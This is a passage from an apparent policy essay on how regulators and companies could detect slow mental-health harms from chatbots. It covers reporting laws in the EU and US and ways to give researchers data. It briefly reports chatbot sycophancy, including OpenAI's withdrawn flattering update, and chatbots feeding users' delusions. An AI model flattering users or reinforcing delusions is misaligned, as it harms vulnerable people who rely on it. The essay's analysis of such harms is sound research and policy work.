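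The warnings probably discouraged some treatment, but the claim that they caused thousands of deaths has little support. After more than twenty years, there is also hardly any evidence that they achieved their purpose. Britain's regulator, the MHRA (2026), has now decided to put a boxed warning in patient leaflets and expects manufacturers to include a warning card with each pack. It says the aim "is not to discourage use" and tells patients not to stop the medicine without speaking to a health professional. The agency could measure from the first month whether patients understand the warning as intended.

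### Applying the threshold to chatbots

A false alarm about chatbots would probably do the most harm to people who have no other support. Some of the Danish psychiatric patients used chatbots to ease loneliness or make sense of their symptoms. If a company blocked emotional conversations for everyone, a person on a long waiting list for therapy might be left without any support. Suddenly removing a chatbot could also distress people who were attached to it, and some would move to a rival with weaker safeguards. An alarm might also lead patients to hide their chatbot use from doctors, which would make real cases harder to find.

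The harm from delay is easier to calculate. Suppose a chatbot gains 20 million users a month, roughly ChatGPT's recent pace, and permanently harms 1 in 10,000 of them. Each month of delay then harms another 2,000 people. But as the product grows, a false alarm would also affect more people, so growth alone does not justify acting on weaker evidence. Whether the losses can be reversed matters more, because a company can restore a feature within a day but can't undo a suicide or a lost job.

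Using the formula also requires measuring different kinds of loss on one scale. Suppose that blocking emotional conversations would deprive a million people of support for a year, whether or not the chatbot causes delusions, and would prevent 10,000 psychotic episodes if it does. Two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether to block the conversations. Someone who considers one episode as bad as 200 people losing support for a year should block them if the probability that the chatbot causes delusions is at least 50%. Someone who considers it as bad as 1,000 people losing support for a year should block them at 10%.

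Warning only the people most at risk avoids much of the difficulty of weighing false alarms against late detection. Søren Østergaard told Aarhus University that the evidence is already good enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He urged caution and said that health professionals should discuss chatbots with their patients. He acknowledged that his team's study did not prove causation. But this step doesn't require proof, because the group is small, the possible harm is grave, and a conversation with a doctor is a small burden.

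Østergaard also wants central regulation, because companies currently decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough. He fears a repeat of social media, which spread worldwide about twenty years before countries began to regulate its effects on young people. That is a good argument against waiting for complete evidence, but it doesn't show which restrictions would prevent more harm than they cause.

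Others think overreaction is the greater danger at present. Commenting on the January survey that linked daily AI use to slightly more depression, Chris Ferguson told the Science Media Centre that people often hype weak evidence during a "technology moral panic", and that the resulting fear can be profitable. In May, a study by much the same team found no harm, so anyone who had restricted chatbots because of the January correlation would have had reason to regret it.

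Ferguson's point about moral panics is a reason to start with a lower estimate of *p* for broad claims about everyone who uses AI. It applies much less to a warning for people with schizophrenia, which rests on case reports and transcripts rather than small survey correlations. The two positions are therefore more compatible than they sound, and it is reasonable to warn people with schizophrenia about delusions now while taking no action yet on users' average mood.

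### A ladder of responses

A chapter of the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who demand very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. Their caution would matter less if people treated accepting a cause and acting on a suspicion as separate decisions. A regulator or company can start with cheap steps and take more expensive ones as the evidence improves.

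| Step | Example | Evidence that could justify it | Main cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Clinics ask every new patient about chatbot use | A plausible mechanism or a few cases | Staff time |
| Warn | Doctors tell people with earlier psychosis which signs to look for | Detailed cases that fit a pattern, with transcripts | Some people give up useful support |
| Change defaults | Memory stays off until the user turns it on | A randomised test in which the feature worsens a credible early sign | A less convenient product |
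| Restrict for some groups | Under-18s can't use romantic companions | Good evidence of harm in that group, or a weaker suspicion of severe and lasting harm | The group loses the benefits or goes elsewhere |
| Withdraw | The company retires a model | Strong evidence of serious harm that milder steps would not prevent | Every user loses the product |

A company should require less evidence to reverse a change in its first week than in its second year, because a false alarm is less disruptive early on. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days in April 2025, users could simply return to the previous version. Withdrawing an AI companion that people have talked to for two years is far more disruptive. The company should also keep the old version ready.

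For delusions, the evidence supports asking all psychiatric patients about their AI use, warning those with a history of psychosis or mania, and testing product defaults such as memory. For emotional dependence, it supports asking about AI use and adding reminders and limits that users can switch off. The evidence of skill loss among adults justifies little more than regularly testing them without AI. The evidence is stronger for schools, because students in the Turkish trial learned less with an ordinary chatbot and about the same as usual with one that gave hints. Making hints the default would place little burden on a school.

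False alarms and late detection are hardest to weigh for young children, because there is hardly any evidence and the damage could last a lifetime. A six-year-old probably loses little by not having an AI companion, so a modest suspicion of harm could justify restricting access to one. Blocking an AI reading tutor would need better evidence, because a false alarm could slow the child's learning.

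Relaxing a precaution also takes evidence, which can take years to gather. In January 2024 the FDA reported that a preliminary review had found no link between GLP-1 drugs, used for diabetes and obesity, and suicidal thoughts, but it could not rule out a small risk. Two years later, the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal behaviour from their labels. By then it had examined 91 trials with 107,910 patients, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Herald (2026). A company that switches off a chatbot feature as a precaution could shorten the wait by leaving it on for a small, randomly chosen group of consenting adults and setting a date to compare the results.

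## Who is obliged to look for slow harms, and who can see the data?

The FDA was able to drop its warning about GLP-1 drugs because it had trial results to examine. No regulator has comparable data on general chatbots. Several laws now require AI companies to file reports of some kind, but lawmakers designed most of them for single alarming events.

| Law | Who reports what | Deadline and recipient | Status in December 2026 | Would a slow harm count? |
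|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 after a death; national authorities | Postponed in practice to December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the provider can link a case to the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; the EU's AI Office | In force | Yes, with the same difficulty |
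| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots report how often they refer users to crisis services | Yearly from July 2027; the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | In force, but no reports due yet | Only if it leads to suicidal thoughts |
| New York's companion law | Operators report nothing | None | In force | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) report critical safety incidents | 15 days; the state's Office of Emergency Services | In force | No |
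| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers report critical safety incidents | 72 hours; New York State | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to | Usually 30 days; the FDA | In force, but the FDA has authorised no chatbot for mental health | Yes, case by case |

### Europe's AI Act

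Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to look for harm. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, chiefly to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and violations of fundamental rights, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Reporting is partly meant to detect risks early, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

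Both duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have technical standards before they had to comply. The postponed provisions include those that, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, define the legal framework for high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to such systems, so they can have little practical effect before those dates.

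A general chatbot is usually not high-risk even under the full rules, because the Act's list covers particular uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing students. An AI tutor that a school uses to grade pupils would probably be high-risk, so its provider would have a duty to monitor whether it weakens pupils' skills. The provider of a chatbot that does the same pupils' homework would have no such duty, even if the chatbot had the same effect.

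Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the models behind the biggest commercial chatbots, so *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) goes too far in arguing that the Act leaves commercial chatbots unregulated. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these models, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out, but a voluntary code of practice fills in some details. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agree to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish these reports.

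These rules can cover slow harms because the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), allows a range of dates for the incident and includes a separate question about when someone detected it. If companies filled in the form properly, regulators could calculate the detection delay for every report.

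The condition on cause is harder to meet. Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's users would be hospitalized with depression in a year anyway, and that the chatbot adds another 200. For any one of the 1,200 patients, the probability that the chatbot was responsible is one in six. The company could decide in good faith that a link was unlikely in every case and report nothing, even though its chatbot had put 200 people in hospital. If "reasonable likelihood" meant better than even odds, a product would have to more than double the risk before a typical case had to be reported.

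European law already requires medical device manufacturers to report trends, meaning statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents that could change the balance of benefit and risk. A similar duty for chatbots would suit slow harms much better than a duty to report individual incidents, since a company can detect an increase without knowing which users it harmed. The company would still need a reliable background rate, and regulators would have to set the definitions in advance so that a change to the classifier used to count incidents could not hide a trend.

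The AI Act bans manipulative and exploitative AI, and its explanation of the ban mentions harms "accumulated over time". But the ban only helps once somebody has evidence that the harm is happening.

### What American states require

American state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025.

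California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general assistant with memory could fit that description, although the law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that person at least every three hours to take a break.

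From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and what procedures they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The state will publish data from the reports. Suppose an app made 20,000 referrals in 2026 and 30,000 in 2027. Its users may have become more distressed, or it may have had 50% more of them. The company may also have started showing the crisis message at milder signs of trouble, which would increase referrals while making the app safer. The law doesn't require operators to report a denominator, such as the number of users, or even how many different people received the referrals. It requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but companies could choose different ones.

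New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The chatbot must tell users that it isn't human when a conversation starts and at least every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations. Operators don't have to send the state any figures, so a company could follow the law and see its users become steadily more dependent without having to tell anyone.

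Two other state laws have stricter reporting deadlines but cover very different dangers. Under California's SB 53, critical safety incidents include injuries that result from the theft of a model's weights or from a developer losing control of a model. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and involves something like a cyberattack or help with weapons of mass destruction. A chatbot that worsened psychosis in 10,000 people one at a time would not meet this definition, because the harm would not come from a single incident or involve anything like those activities.

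New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. It shortens the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A 72-hour deadline makes sense for a stolen model, because other people may need to act that week. For dependence that develops over a year, the shorter deadline makes no difference, but a requirement to check for it at regular intervals would be useful. Neither law was meant to protect users' mental health, so the lack of such a requirement is a gap between laws rather than a fault in either one.

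### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

US medical device law has the strongest tools for following a harm over time. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, a lower threshold than the EU's "reasonable likelihood". For some devices, the FDA can also order a follow-up study of up to three years, or longer if that is needed to assess how the device affects children's growth and development.

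As with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, these powers depend on what the company says its product is for. Software intended to treat depression is a medical device, but software intended to help people relax or chat usually is not. A company can therefore avoid the duties by not marketing its product as a treatment, even though users still ask it for treatment.

As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Yet nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Two companies advertise that their purpose-built chatbots have an FDA designation, but this only speeds up review of a narrow medical use and doesn't guarantee authorisation. GAO also notes that companies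 can't turn off sycophancy with a single setting and have to adjust several things, including the model's instructions and what it is rewarded for in training.

In November 2025, the FDA asked the outside experts on its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical psychotherapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription or if children used it. The campaign group Public Citizen urged the FDA to require at least two well-designed randomised trials, according to *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026) in the group's medicines newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills.

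Two trials would be a reasonable test of whether such a product works, but they would probably miss a rare harm and would certainly miss one that took longer to appear than the trials lasted. The FDA would also have to require monitoring after approval.

Developers of therapy chatbots are not used to such monitoring. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built products. Many described technical safeguards, and 12 of the products used models further trained on selected material such as therapy transcripts, but few studies tracked harmful events systematically. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) also warns that chatbots and wellness apps have little or no monitoring once they are on the market.

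Bockting and colleagues want governments to treat general chatbots as high-risk, like medical devices, and to test them for harm to public health before release. That would close the gap, but a general assistant has thousands of uses, and testing each new model the way treatments are tested for FDA approval could take longer than the model stays in service. They also propose a public register where users, relatives and professionals can report harm from any chatbot. This would be much easier to introduce, but it would have the weaknesses of every voluntary reporting system.

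Courts may draw the boundary differently from the FDA. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. If such a claim succeeds, a company could be responsible for what its chatbot does rather than for how it advertises the product.

### Questions from federal agencies

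In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, before and after release. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

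Orders like these can reach internal research that a company would never publish. But they provide only a single snapshot, and the findings can take years to appear. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to explain their data practices, and it reported on the answers in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes that much of what Congress knows comes from short-term studies or from the companies themselves. She suggests that Congress could fund studies that follow users for longer. Researchers would also need access to usage records, which funding alone would not secure.

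### Three ways to let outsiders see the data

Outsiders can get company data in published figures, through secure access for approved researchers, or from users who donate their own transcripts.

| | Published figures | Secure access | Donated transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | All users | All users or a random sample | Volunteers |
| Who defines the harm | The company | The researchers | The researchers |
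| Main risk to privacy | Small, if the groups are large | Researchers handle sensitive chats | Chats may expose relatives and friends |
| Link to health records | None | Possible with consent | Possible with consent |
| Follow-up over years | If the company keeps publishing | If the company keeps the records | If the user kept the chats |

Companies' published figures are the quickest to produce and the hardest to check. Only OpenAI could have estimated how many of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it could decide not to do so again. A law could require companies to publish the same figures every quarter, along with the number of users, the definition used and the classifier's error rates. Whenever the method changed, companies would have to report results from both the old and new methods for an overlap period.

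Secure access gives outsiders far more control. The existing legal model is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. A researcher applies to a national regulator, shows that she is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, and explains what she needs. If the regulator approves the request, the platform must provide the data. This route opened in October 2025.

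Under the Digital Services Act, the research must concern "systemic risks", which include serious effects on people's physical and mental wellbeing. Slow harms clearly qualify, and researchers don't need to show that anyone has been hurt before they start looking. The platforms must also assess these risks every year. The Digital Services Act is therefore better suited to slow harms than the reporting duties in the AI Act.

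Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has limited reach over chatbots because it covers only very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. But if a designation covers only search, OpenAI could argue that other conversations, such as one about loneliness, fall outside it. A companion app with two million users would be too small to qualify, however severely it harmed them.

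The United States has no equivalent law. Senator Chris Coons, who co-leads a bill to open social media platforms to independent researchers, told the psychologist Mitch Prinstein in 2025 that he was developing a similar bill for AI companies. Prinstein asked in his written reply (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025) for large sets of anonymised conversations, access to training data and algorithms, and a way to link chatbot use to health records with users' consent. He argued that research that companies fund and control has an inherent conflict of interest.

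Prinstein's first and last requests conflict, because nobody can link a truly anonymous conversation to a health record. The safest arrangement is probably for a third party to match conversations to records and let researchers analyze them inside a secure system, where staff check every result before it leaves. Few users would agree to this linking, and those who did might be unusually healthy or unusually angry with the company.

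Researchers could collect donated transcripts without a new law, since ChatGPT users can already download their own history. Doctors could collect them alongside clinical reports, as Morrin and colleagues propose. But the rate of harm among volunteers can be very different from the rate among all users. If 5% of users had been harmed and harmed users were three times as likely as others to donate, harm would appear in about 14% of the donated histories. If harmed users were only a third as likely to donate, perhaps because they were ill or still trusted the chatbot, it would appear in fewer than 2%. Donated transcripts are therefore much better for showing what a harm looks like than for measuring how common it is.

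Companies will object that giving researchers access to data exposes trade secrets. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can ask the regulator to change a request for that reason, but it must suggest another way to provide what the researcher needs. The strength of the objection depends on the data. To find out whether heavy users become isolated, a researcher needs dates, model versions, time spent and some conversations, none of which would help a rival build a better model. The training data and algorithms that Prinstein requests are more sensitive, but they matter more for explaining harm than for detecting it.

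The company's control over definitions is a bigger problem than secrecy, and it is easier to fix. A panel of outside clinicians could write its own definition of a developing delusion, and the company could apply both definitions to the same conversations. If the company's definition flagged 0.07% of users and the panel's flagged 0.2%, readers would learn how much the estimate depended on the definition. The panel could write its definition using donated transcripts, without seeing any other users' chats.

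Current law does little to make companies keep records long enough for slow harms to appear. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but general chatbots are mostly outside that rule. Privacy law generally pushes companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it. Lawmakers who want early warning of slow harms would have to say explicitly that a minimal record of exposure is worth keeping.

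### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

Some researchers have started organising without waiting for new laws. The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Psychologists and civil society leaders attended, according to the coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). Lawyers and parents also came, Chatterjee (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*.

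Zak Stein, a psychologist, founded the coalition with support from Prinstein, the Center for Humane Technology and other groups. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy organisation, announced in February that it was joining and listed the coalition's aims as documenting the risks of AI, informing safer design and public policy, and helping clinicians recognise and treat related conditions.

Conference participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a blog post that draws on the coalition's announcements. The areas include mental illness, dependence, thinking and learning, social relationships, and child development, so the agenda gives slower harms much more weight than research has so far. The coalition also plans shared research infrastructure and a literature review that it will keep updating. Common measurements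 would be especially useful because studies of dependence use so many different scales that researchers can't easily combine the results.

SmarterArticles reports that Prinstein has surveyed more than 2,000 American middle-school pupils, and that between two and four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. The survey can't show whether chatbots caused that preference, but repeating it every year with the same questions could show whether the preference is spreading. Pupils also told him they used chatbots for reasons they would not share with parents or teachers, so surveys of parents probably miss some of that use.

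The coalition's own case collection is less promising. The coalition invites people to describe changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after long use of AI, and its form, like the Human Line Project's, attracts those who already blame the technology. Anonymity should make people more willing to write, but researchers can't link an anonymous story to medical records or easily tell whether two people have described the same case. Fairplay says only adults may take part, so teenagers can't submit their own accounts.

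The coalition describes its literature review as a joint effort between research and advocacy. Campaigners can reach families that universities would not find, and they can press for access to data. But like companies, they have a position to defend. The coalition could address that concern by publishing its study plans in advance and committing to release its results even if it finds no harm. It cannot make companies hand over conversations or usage records, so for now its members will have to work mainly with volunteers and whatever data companies choose to share.
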